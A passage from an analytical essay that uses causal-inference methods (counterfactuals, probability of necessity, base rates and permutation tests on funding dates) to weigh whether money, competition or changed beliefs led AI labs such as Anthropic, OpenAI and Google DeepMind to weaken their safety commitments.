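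One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that others had discussed the change at length without mentioning how rich Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, would become when Anthropic went public. Those financial stakes are a fair reason for caution, but they are weak evidence about this decision, because employees who wanted to keep the old commitment presumably owned shares too.

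Pressure can also change a company's beliefs without changing anyone's mind, because the company may listen more to people who already hold convenient views. Those people can be sincere. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky said in the comments on his own post that his earlier writing had consistently discussed escape clauses and had relied on government action rather than voluntary pauses. If that is right, part of what changed was who was in charge of the policy. Karnofsky's role could also be explained by his experience, since he had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

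Finally, people can cite a belief to justify a decision they have already made, in which case the belief didn't cause it. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, and if so, he did not invent his reasons in February 2026. But this doesn't show whether competition and the need for money helped form those reasons, because Anthropic faced both throughout that year.

### What happens when an observer controls for one factor

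Researchers often try to isolate one cause by "controlling for" another, which means comparing cases where the second is the same. If the second is a mediator, meaning the first acts partly through it, this removes part of the effect they want to measure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong competition raises the probability of a reversal by 30 percentage points, of which 20 come from a greater need for money and 10 from everything else. An observer who compares only labs with equal capital need will find the 10-point effect and may report that competition hardly matters once money is taken into account. That would badly understate the effect of competition, because the 10 points measure only how much competition would matter if it could not change a lab's need for money.

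The choice affects policy. A rule that binds every lab would reduce both competition and the need for capital it creates, so the 30 points are the relevant figure. Guaranteed public funding for labs that keep racing would address only the 20 points.

Comparing labs that need the same amount of capital can also introduce an error. If two labs need equal amounts of money but only one has serious rivals, the other must need the money for another reason, such as its leaders' desire to grow as fast as possible. If such leaders are also more willing to drop a safety commitment, the lab without rivals would be more likely to drop one than a typical lab without rivals, and the comparison would understate the effect of competition.

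The usual mistake with a confounder is to leave it out. An observer who ignores growing capabilities will attribute some of their effect to money. Capabilities should be part of the comparison, but they are hard to include because they have grown at all the frontier labs at once, and no lab in 2026 still works with the models of 2023.

Money may also have its effect by changing what a lab's leaders believe. So even if they sincerely thought a policy was wrong, money may still have been a cause.

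### Four cases and three patterns

Even a perfect diagram does not show what caused a particular reversal. Identifying the cause also requires a definition of "cause". The usual starting point is the counterfactual definition, under which a factor caused the reversal if the reversal would not have happened without it, all else being the same.

If we consider only money pressure and competition, and each is either present or absent, there are four cases. The table shows three of the patterns a lab's behavior might follow across them.

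| Money pressure | Competition | Pattern A: both needed | Pattern B: competition decides | Pattern C: either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No reversal | No reversal | No reversal |
| Present | Absent | No reversal | No reversal | Reversal |
| Absent | Present | No reversal | Reversal | Reversal |
| Present | Present | Reversal | Reversal | Reversal |

All three patterns give the same result in the bottom row, where the lab is under both pressures. An observer who sees only that case can't tell the patterns apart without evidence about what the lab would have done in another row.

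The causes still play different roles in each pattern. A factor is necessary if the reversal would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it alone would have produced the reversal.

| Pattern | Money pressure | Competition | Reversals prevented by removing money pressure alone | By removing competition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Necessary, not sufficient | Necessary, not sufficient | 100% | 100% |
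| B | Neither | Necessary and sufficient | 0% | 100% |
| C | Sufficient, not necessary | Sufficient, not necessary | 0% | 0% |

The shares of blame in the last two columns need not add up to 100%. In pattern A they add up to 200%, because removing either pressure prevents every reversal. In pattern C they add up to zero, because removing only one pressure prevents none of the reversals, although removing both would prevent them all.

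One way to make the shares total 100% is to average over the orders in which the two pressures could have arrived. This gives a 50–50 split in both A and C, even though relieving the lab's money pressure would prevent the reversal in A but not in C. Calling a reversal "half about money" is therefore close to useless without specifying whether both pressures were needed or either was enough.

Pattern C is a case of overdetermination, in which more than one cause would have been enough alone. The simple counterfactual definition fails here, because neither pressure passes its test even though the reversal obviously had a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions one repair in its review of earlier work, which is to look for sets of conditions that were enough for the outcome and count a factor as a cause if one of those sets would not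 be enough without it. In pattern C, each pressure is enough by itself, so both are causes. In pattern B, money pressure is still not a cause, because competition is enough without it.

The same paper distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where two factors could each have produced the outcome but one prevented the other from operating. For example, if the leadership ended the pause commitment in February because of competition, and investors would otherwise have demanded its end in April, then competition was the cause, even though the commitment would have ended anyway. Evidence that investors would have made that demand therefore doesn't show that they did.

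Whether a cause is sufficient also depends on the circumstances. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes sufficiency in every context from sufficiency in the actual one. If competition was enough to end Anthropic's pause commitment, it was enough when no law required such commitments and the company could rewrite its own. Under a strict law, the same competition might not have ended the commitment.

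Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers one of the missing rows. It promises that Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had the lead. The policy also promises a delay, if one is needed to match competitors' safeguards, when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards. The first promise applies to a lab that may still need money but has no close competitor, and it implies that such a lab would hold back. If that is true, pattern C is wrong, but A and B both remain possible.

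This is weak evidence, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and the promise requires nothing of it until then. Investors might also press hardest at that point, because a lead is valuable.

A lab that faced competition but no financial pressure would help separate the effects of money and competition. Such labs are scarce, partly because competition creates the need for money. A self-financed lab comes closest, but comparing labs this way has its own problems.

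The link between money and competition also complicates pattern C. Suppose a lab is under money pressure only because it has rivals. Without the rivals, it would face neither pressure and would not have reversed its commitment, so competition was necessary. Competition counts as unnecessary only if we imagine the rivals gone and the money pressure still there. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the lab and still disagree about whether competition was necessary, because one imagines removing only the rivals and the other imagines the money pressure disappearing with them.

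### The probability of necessity

In practice nobody knows which pattern a lab follows, so the best available answer is a probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the relevant one, and Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, connects it to the legal standard that a defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the harm. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred:

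PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

X is the suspected cause, such as high capital need, and Y is the reversal. Yₓ′ is what would have happened to Y if X had been false. For a lab under both pressures, the PN of money pressure is 1 in pattern A and 0 in patterns B and C. A low PN does not show that a factor was harmless, because in pattern C money pressure alone would have been enough to cause the reversal. Pearl measures this separately with the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the outcome in a case where neither was present.

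Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what data would narrow down the probability of necessity (PN). To illustrate with an invented example, suppose capital need was high in 50 of 100 decisions about safety commitments, and 40 of those 50 ended in a reversal. It was low in the other 50, and 10 of those ended in a reversal.

Without further assumptions, the 80% and 20% figures are compatible with any PN from 0 to 1, despite the large gap between them. The missing number is how many of the 100 decisions would have ended in a reversal if someone had removed the high capital need wherever it existed. An experiment could provide that number, but without the observed frequencies it would not limit PN either.

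Suppose the missing number, the count of decisions that would have ended in a reversal if capital need had always been low, is 20. Ten of these are the reversals that happened with low capital need, so only 10 of the 50 high-need decisions would have ended in a reversal anyway. At least 30 of the 40 high-need reversals therefore depended on capital need, and PN is between 75% and 100%.

Now suppose the number is 40, because the labs that needed the most money also had the fastest-growing capabilities, which were also pushing them toward a reversal. Then 30 of the high-need decisions would have ended in a reversal even without the capital need. Up to 10 of these could be decisions in which the lab actually kept its commitment, so between 20 and 30 of the 40 actual reversals would have happened anyway. PN falls to between 25% and 50%, although the observed frequencies are the same.

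In general, with both kinds of data, the limits are:

- **Lower limit:** [P(Y) − P(Yₓ′)] / P(X and Y), or 0 if this is negative.
- **Upper limit:** [P(not Yₓ′) − P(not X and not Y)] / P(X and Y), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

If needing capital never prevents a lab from reversing a commitment, PN equals the lower limit. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because some investors might want a lab to keep its promises if they value its reputation for safety.

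Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Without confounding, this guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) above 50%. In the example, high capital need is associated with four times the risk, but with confounding PN could be as low as 25%.

Nobody has data of this kind for the labs. There are only a few frontier labs, and no one can randomly assign them different levels of capital need. Zhu traced 710 commitments, but these amount to far fewer independent observations because a lab's capital need is the same for every commitment it changes in one revision. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) studies how knowing part of the causal diagram can help tighten the limits on such probabilities. A partial diagram would help here, but it would not replace the missing cases. For now,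 any precise percentage for the probability that money was necessary for a given reversal rests on judgment rather than measurement.

### Whether, when and in what form

People who disagree about why a reversal happened are sometimes explaining different things. One may be explaining why the lab loosened its policy at all, another why it did so in a particular month, and a third why the new policy looks the way it does.

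Anthropic's main public reason for the new RSP was that it would lose ground by pausing while others continued. That is a reason to drop the commitment at some point, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. By its own account, the company had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind, though it thought that choice was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky gives separate reasons for the timing. He thought the old policy was distorting risk assessments every day. He also thought that dropping it at the last possible moment, which might come soon, would send a worse signal to other companies. He saw the change as urgent and wished it had happened much faster. These reasons depend heavily on growing capabilities, which were bringing the higher thresholds closer.

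Competition may have ended Anthropic's pause commitment without having much to do with what replaced it, since Anthropic had other options. It could have defined the safeguards for more capable models so loosely that compliance was easy, but Anthropic says this would have undermined the intent of the policy. It could also have kept the commitment until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky does not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he expected two incompatible plans to cause confusion. Anthropic instead replaced the commitment with public goals and regular risk reports, which fits his view that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

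Money could have affected any of these separately. If an approaching funding round led Anthropic to reverse its safety commitment in February instead of June, then without the round the reversal would still have happened by the end of the year, but not in February.

### What an answerable claim has to specify

To test the claim that "Anthropic dropped its pledge because of money", one first has to say which change it refers to. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in February 2026 and weakened its commitments about future ones, so the claim cannot be about protections already in place. It could be about the pause commitment, or about stronger protection against model theft, which Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry without promising to provide it alone. It could also be about the escape clause, which originally covered only an "extreme emergency".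 Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy to include cases where competitors were about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

A claim about what would have happened "without the money pressure" also needs a specific comparison. The phrase might mean that Anthropic already had the cash for its computing bills, that it needed far less computing, or that its investors had promised never to object to a pause. If it needed less computing because its rivals had slowed down, the comparison removes competition as well. Anyone making the claim should also specify whether the leaders' beliefs stay the same or can change along with the pressure.

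A claim that one thing caused another needs dates for both. Funding that arrived in January 2026 would have come too late to affect the beliefs Karnofsky had been acting on for most of 2025, but funding in 2024 might have affected them.

One answerable version of the question is whether Anthropic's pause commitment would still have been in force on 1 March 2026 if the company had secured enough money at the start of 2025 to pay for its planned computing through 2028, and its rivals had been as strong as they actually were. Someone who thinks competition alone was enough to end the commitment should answer no, even if they agree that Anthropic needed a great deal of money.

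## Setting policy changes against the dates of funding rounds

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment as it secured $30 billion in new funding. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats* put threats from the US Department of Defense in its headline instead. Both the funding and the threats came within weeks of the change, but that timing is weak evidence of a motive unless we know how often a policy change would fall near a funding round or political dispute by chance.

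### A chronology of rounds and revisions

The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's framework revisions alongside their fundraising, some notable model releases and the main political events. The labels "weaker", "stronger" and "mixed" are based on the labs' own changelogs and the text comparisons described earlier. Private companies usually name their funding rounds by letter, such as Series E and Series F.

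| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first RSP |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework |
| Early October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 (mixed): looser pause promise and less frequent testing, but a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's Series E: $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion |
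| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 (mixed): new capability thresholds, one promise dropped |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI raises $40 billion at $300 billion, to arrive in stages |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework (mixed) |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 (weaker): security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| About 1 August 2025 | OpenAI raises $8.3 billion of the $40 billion |
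| September 2025 | Anthropic's Series F: $13 billion at $183 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI shareholders sell existing shares at $500 billion |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex; Google upgrades Deep Think |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic's Series G: $30 billion at $380 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 (weaker, with new reporting duties) |
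| Late February 2026 | Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI announces $110 billion in new investment |
| March 2026 | White House recommends overriding state AI laws |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI closes the same round at $122 billion, valuation $852 billion |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 (mostly clarification) |
| April 2026 | Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow |
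| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 (stronger): the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 (direction unclear): revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic's Series H: $65 billion at $965 billion; Claude Opus 4.8 released |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI announces a confidential draft S-1 |
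| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 (mixed) |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its public S-1 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 |

Many revisions strengthen some commitments and weaken others. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to say publicly when it redacts a risk report, but it now has to show the full report to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Whether a revision counts as a weakening can also depend on which account one reads. Anthropic's web page of policy updates mentions the new thresholds in version 2.1, but only the changelog inside the policy mentions that the same revision dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level ahead of time.

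A funding round may not have a single date. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) dates Series G to 12 February, while *Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation* (2026), from Anthropic's law firm, Orrick, describes it as completed on 17 February. Some of the money was also committed earlier. According to Anthropic, Series G included part of the investments that Microsoft and NVIDIA had already announced, and Series H included $15 billion in earlier commitments from large cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the company's last completed round in the table, which closed 32 days later with $12 billion more (OpenAI, 2026).

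For some of the smaller rounds, the best available date is a month. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* gives only the month for Series E and Series F, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round* places OpenAI's 2024 round in early October. The table lacks dates for the money Anthropic raised before 2025, so the calculations for Anthropic below start in January 2025.

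It also matters who receives the money. The October 2025 sale of OpenAI shares was a secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sold to new ones (The Decoder, 2026). Such a sale can make employees rich, but it does not pay for chips, so it does not belong in a count of fundraising events. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public mostly raised money for the company. Existing holders supplied about 24 million of the 980 million shares, and the company's own part was worth $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

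### How often a change falls near a round by chance

Suppose an observer calls a policy change "near" a fundraising event if it comes within 30 days before or after it. Each event then has a 61-day window, including the day itself. If a lab has five fundraising events in a year and their windows don't overlap, 305 of the 365 days are near one, so a change with no connection to money would still fall near a fundraising event 84% of the time.

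This percentage is the base rate, and it limits how much a coincidence can show. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here it is

P(near a round | money caused the change) / P(near a round | something else did)

The top number cannot be more than 1, and the bottom number is the base rate, 0.84, so the ratio is at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who first thought there was an even chance that money was the cause could raise that to at most about 54% after learning that the change came near a round.

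The coincidence is stronger evidence when a lab raises money less often. The windows around four separate funding events in two years cover 244 of 730 days, or 33%. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 3, which could raise the same person's confidence that money explains the change from 50% to 75%.

A narrower window also lowers the base rate. With ten days on either side, five events cover 29% of a year and the limit rises to 3.5. But RSP 3.0 came twelve days after Series G, so it would no longer count as near. The width has to be chosen before looking at the dates, because an observer who picks it afterward can make almost any change seem close to an event.

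Anthropic's actual base rate depends on the period. In the twelve months up to RSP 3.0, the 30-day windows around Series E, F and G cover about 42% of the days, so a policy change inside a window can multiply the odds that money was the cause by at most 2.4. From December 2025 through November 2026, after fundraising had sped up, the windows cover 64% of the days, which lowers the limit to 1.6. Someone who had put the chance that money was the cause at 25% could therefore raise it to at most 44% using the first period, or 34% using the second.

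OpenAI changed its framework 15 days after its $40 billion round. The windows around its two headline rounds cover about a quarter of the days from October 2024 through September 2025, so the limit is roughly 4. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, reports that OpenAI raised another $8.3 billion of the promised money around the start of August. If that counts as a separate event, the base rate rises to 42% and the limit falls to 2.4. Counting it would therefore weaken the case for money considerably, even though it happened more than three months after the policy change.

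All these limits are generous, because they assume that the other possible causes are unrelated to the fundraising calendar. But labs tend to raise money when they have a new model to show. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the week before it announced Series G, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company released Opus 4.8 on the same day as Series H. A stronger model also gives a lab reason to review its safety thresholds. Among the revisions since January 2025 whose nearest round has an exact date, RSP 3.3 came closest to a round, two days before Series H. The new model could explain that timing just as well as the money could.

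### Shuffling the dates

One revision that coincides with a funding round is weak evidence, but a pattern across many revisions could be stronger. A permutation test checks for such a pattern. It keeps the fundraising dates fixed, moves the revisions to other dates, and counts how often the moved revisions match the fundraising dates at least as well as the real ones do.

Anthropic's record is a small example. The company revised its RSP seven times in the 699 days from January 2025 through November 2026. It had eight fundraising events in that period, counting the Amazon investment and the three steps of its public share sale. The windows around these events cover 357 days, or 51% of the period, if the fifteenth is used where only the month is known. Five of the seven revisions fall inside the windows, all except versions 2.2 and 3.4. If the revisions had fallen on random dates, between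 three and four would be inside on average.

| How the revisions move | Chance of five or more matches |
|---|---|
| Each to any day in the period | 24% |
| Each to any day in the same calendar year | 41% |
| All together, keeping the gaps between them | 14% |

Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they take a pattern seriously. The first version of the test is the simplest, but it doesn't account for Anthropic both raising money and revising its policy more often in 2026, which alone produces matches. The second version does. Policy versions 3.1 to 3.4 partly tidied up version 3.0, so they are hardly separate decisions. The third version of the test allows for this by moving the whole sequence of revisions by the same number of days, and a revision pushed past the end of the period reappears at the start.

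The result also depends on what counts as fundraising. The Amazon investment, which appears in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* on an investor site, was part of a deal in which Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Someone might reasonably call that deal a supply contract. If we exclude the investment, only four of the seven revisions match, and the first version of the test gives 39%.

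Anyone free to try many delays between deciding on a revision and publishing it will probably find one that fits the funding dates. With the same dates, moving all seven revisions earlier by 30 to 42 days puts every one near a fundraising event. An observer could justify that shift by assuming that the company decides on a revision about five weeks before publishing it, but two weeks and three months are also plausible.

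The test found no pattern, but seven revisions are too few for that to be good evidence that money had no influence. Suppose money caused half of all weakenings, and these always came within 30 days of a fundraising event. With a base rate of 51%, about three-quarters of all weakenings would then fall within 30 days of one. The test would need 25 to 30 independent weakenings to distinguish that from chance four times out of five. Anthropic has published only nine versions of its RSP since 2023, including the original.

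### A placebo test on strengthenings

Another check is to apply the same method to changes that strengthen a policy. If investors push labs to weaken their policies, weakenings should fall near funding rounds more often than strengthenings do. If strengthenings fall near rounds just as often, the timing probably has another explanation, such as a busy year.

Version 3.2 is the clearest strengthening in Anthropic's recent record. It gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and it came 29 days before Series H and in the same month as Amazon's investment. Version 2.2, a clear weakening, came at least 44 days after Series E and was not near any round in the table. Version 3.0, the largest weakening, was near a round.

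Other safety measures also fall close to fundraising. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report, as it had promised to do for its strongest new models, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Series G followed two days later, so the report came much closer to the round than RSP 3.0 did. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) found that both labs published warnings about fast AI progress in the same fortnight that they released new models and filed to go public. Stan saw a contradiction in this, but for the placebo test it means that cautious acts cluster around fundraising too.

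Strengthened commitments are a poor placebo if money can produce them too. A lab about to sell shares may want to reassure customers and regulators, and some investors may value outside review. Changes that investors have no reason to care about, such as corrected spelling, would make a cleaner comparison, but labs often make those in the same revision as the important ones.

### What each explanation predicts about order

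Whether a policy change came before or after a funding round can be more informative than the number of days between them. If investors insist on a looser policy, the lab will probably agree to it before they sign, because they lose much of their leverage afterward. But the lab could promise the change privately and publish it once it has the money. A lab worried about its next round could also loosen its policy at any time before that round, even right after closing the last one. A change that comes after closing is therefore weaker evidence of pressure from that round's investors, but it doesn't rule that pressure out.

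Investors can also keep some leverage after a funding round closes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI depends on the company going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon's further $20 billion for Anthropic depends on commercial milestones. A lab that hasn't yet met such conditions still has a financial reason to avoid a pause.

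If competition is the cause, the change should come soon after a rival's release, or shortly before one of the lab's own releases that the old policy would have delayed. Here too, the timing could easily be a coincidence, because releases are frequent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed six systems for which the company had already published safety findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. With six evenly spaced releases a year, every day falls within 30 days of one, and Anthropic has several rivals. A match with a rival's release is informative only if something singles that release out, such as a document that mentions it.

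A changed belief should follow new evidence or a new argument, whatever the state of the lab's finances. Anthropic wrote in its note of 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. RSP 3.0 came two weeks later, as one would expect if a changed belief were the cause. But the company had said something similar about an earlier model, Opus 4.5, so the difficulty was not new in February.

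Political pressure should produce a change between the threat and its deadline, and the change should concern whatever the government was demanding.

### Anticipation, delay and constant fundraising

To tell which came first, we need the date of the lab's decision and the date it first expected the money, which is usually well before the funding was announced. According to Fortune (2025), Bloomberg reported on 26 March 2025 that OpenAI was close to completing its $40 billion deal, five days before OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced it. The company's leaders must have known even earlier. Bloomberg said most of the financing in the 2026 round had been in the works for months.

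The expectation of a public share sale can last even longer. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June and said it now had the option to go public. Its public filing (Anthropic, 2026) came almost five months later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so these dates are steps in one process. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not decided on timing when it disclosed its own draft. The prospect of selling shares could therefore affect a lab's policy even when no funding round is near.

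A delay in publishing a policy change can affect whether the test counts it as near a funding round. Anthropic expanded its rules for reporting violations of the RSP and released them to staff in February 2026, but did not post them publicly until 24 March. The public posting came 40 days after Series G, too late to count as near it, but the internal release was at most 16 days from the round.

Widening the window to allow for negotiations makes it more likely that a policy change will fall inside it by chance. A window that opens 90 days before each announcement and closes 30 days after it is 121 days long. Three rounds can then cover almost a whole year, so a policy change that falls inside a window is almost no evidence that funding influenced it.

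OpenAI comes close to this situation without any widening. After the March 2025 deal it collected the money in stages, then spent months arranging the next round, closed it in March 2026, disclosed a draft S-1 in June and was looking for another $30 billion in September. That leaves almost no period without fundraising to use as a comparison. For a lab like this, it makes more sense to ask how badly it needed money when it changed a policy. A change made while most of a year's computing bill was unfunded would be stronger evidence that money was the reason than one made just after investors had covered the bill. But outsiders rarely know when that funding was secured.

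### The crowded month of February 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the first week or so of February, published the sabotage report on 10 February, announced Series G on 12 February and released RSP 3.0 on 24 February. OpenAI and Google both released stronger systems that month, and OpenAI announced its $110 billion funding round three days after RSP 3.0. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a minor outlet citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the deadline as 28 February.

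Investors completed Anthropic's Series G at least a week before the company published its weaker policy, RSP 3.0, so they did not need to see it published first. They might still have asked for a private assurance, or Anthropic might have been thinking of later investors. Series H came 93 days after RSP 3.0, and the company had its draft S-1 ready four days after Series H.

OpenAI's funding announcement also came too late to have caused the change. But the deal had been in preparation for months, so Anthropic's leaders may well have heard about it and expected a richer rival. In that case, OpenAI's fundraising would have added to the competitive pressure on Anthropic.

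On timing alone, the Pentagon's ultimatum seems a much better explanation than the funding round. If it was the only ultimatum in the 699 days used above, its window covers just 9% of them, and the likelihood ratio can be at most about 11, compared with 2.4 for the funding round. But the new RSP didn't change the disputed restrictions, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Pentagon deemed Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove them. The limit of 11 is also too high, because people picked out the ultimatum after the fact. If there had been an executive order or a hearing in Congress that month instead, they would have linked the new policy to that. Counting every political event that someone might have noticed would make the base rate much higher.

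The ultimatum also seems to have come too late to prompt RSP 3.0. The policy was a comprehensive rewrite, and AI Coachella Valley reports that Amodei and the board approved it unanimously. A company is unlikely to write and approve such a policy within a few days of a threat, though the dispute could have affected the release date.

The same reasoning weakens the link to Series G. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic could have decided at any point between early 2025 and February 2026. Series E, Series F and Series G all fall within that period, as do many releases by rivals. The date of the first full draft, or of the board's vote, would narrow down the timing of the decision more than further study of the public calendar.

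## Comparing labs and industries that differ in their need for money

Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete for the same researchers, customers and chips, so they face roughly the same competition. But Google can fund DeepMind largely from its profits, while Anthropic has to raise money from outsiders. Comparing the two labs therefore isolates the need for outside money better than any other available comparison. If both loosen their commitments, that need cannot be the whole explanation. If only Anthropic does, the need for money becomes a more likely explanation.

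A reversal at a self-financed lab would show that, at least for that lab, money pressure and competition were not both needed. It would not show whether money pressure could also be enough without competition. Testing that would require a lab that needs a great deal of money and has no serious rivals, and no such lab exists.

The labs also differ in ways unrelated to financing. Google had a large advertising business and many government customers before it had a frontier model, while Anthropic's founders made safety a central purpose of the company and promised more from the start. A rich parent company doesn't remove money pressure entirely either, because DeepMind's leaders still have to persuade Google's management to fund them. Outsiders would see even less of that pressure than of pressure from investors.

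### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise followed staff protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find and track objects in drone footage. According to the evidence collected for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google's contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside the company thought it could lead to larger defense work. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

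Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security.

The need for money explains this change poorly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, at most 0.25% of the $80 billion that Google has since planned to raise for AI. Google may well have wanted this contract and larger ones after it, but a company can want more revenue without depending on anyone to keep its lab running.

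The stated reason combines a belief about what is good for democracies with competition between countries. Political pressure may also have contributed, since a new administration had taken office two weeks earlier. Google's employees also seem to have had less influence than in 2018. Google dismissed more than 50 of them in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2026, about 600 signed a letter against Pentagon work, but this didn't prevent a deal.

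Hassabis took part in the change even though the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind had kept its technology out of military and surveillance work. He may have sincerely changed his mind or given way to his employer, and the blog post is consistent with either explanation.

Other companies made similar changes around the same time. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors that November. OpenAI, which depends on outside investors, moved ten months before Meta and thirteen months before Google. We would expect this order if the need for capital mattered, but three companies are too few to give it much weight. It seems more informative that all three ended up with similar policies on military use, which suggests shared causes, such as the same potential customer and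 rivals.

### Pause commitments at self-financed labs

The Future of Life Institute's panel found in 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. One of its seven reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. These judgments are brief, so they are worth checking against the companies' own documents.

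The texts broadly support the panel. Zhu found that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta replaced a promise not to release high-risk models with permission to deploy them once it has reduced the risk.

So a lab can reverse a safety commitment without outside funding. Google DeepMind's new provision mentions competitors, as do OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is what one would expect if competition influenced all three.

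This does not show that funding had no effect at Anthropic or OpenAI. People who have never smoked also get lung cancer, but smoking still causes most cases among smokers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of self-financed labs facing strong competition reverse a commitment, and 90% of otherwise identical labs that need outside money do. Reversals would be common among self-financed labs, but a third of the reversals at labs that need outside money would not have happened without that need.

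Labs also react to one another, which can hide an effect of money. Meta published its new framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. If Anthropic acted because it needed money, and Meta was reacting to Anthropic, then money contributed to Meta's reversal even though Meta didn't need any. Comparing the two labs would then make the need for money look less important than it was. This problem affects Google DeepMind's 2025 revision less because it came before Anthropic's, though OpenAI had already published its own provision about competitors in April 2025.

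### Whether labs with outside investors weakened more

A yes-or-no comparison cannot show whether capital need makes a reversal larger. Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison of size. Zhu did not group the developers by financing, but adding up the published counts for each group gives these shares:

| Main source of money | Developers | Weakened | All changes to existing commitments | Share weakened |
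|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | Anthropic, OpenAI | 133 | 149 | 89% |
| Mixed | xAI | 43 | 66 | 65% |
| Own or parent company's profits | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 54 | 92 | 59% |

The "weakened" column includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document. Naver is a South Korean internet company. xAI fits neither of the other groups well, because it raised money from outside investors and now belongs to SpaceX, which has other businesses and has sold shares to the public. The counts add up to 307 changes, but the paper's text gives 306. The extra one seems to be in Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, and leaving it out would not change the 59%.

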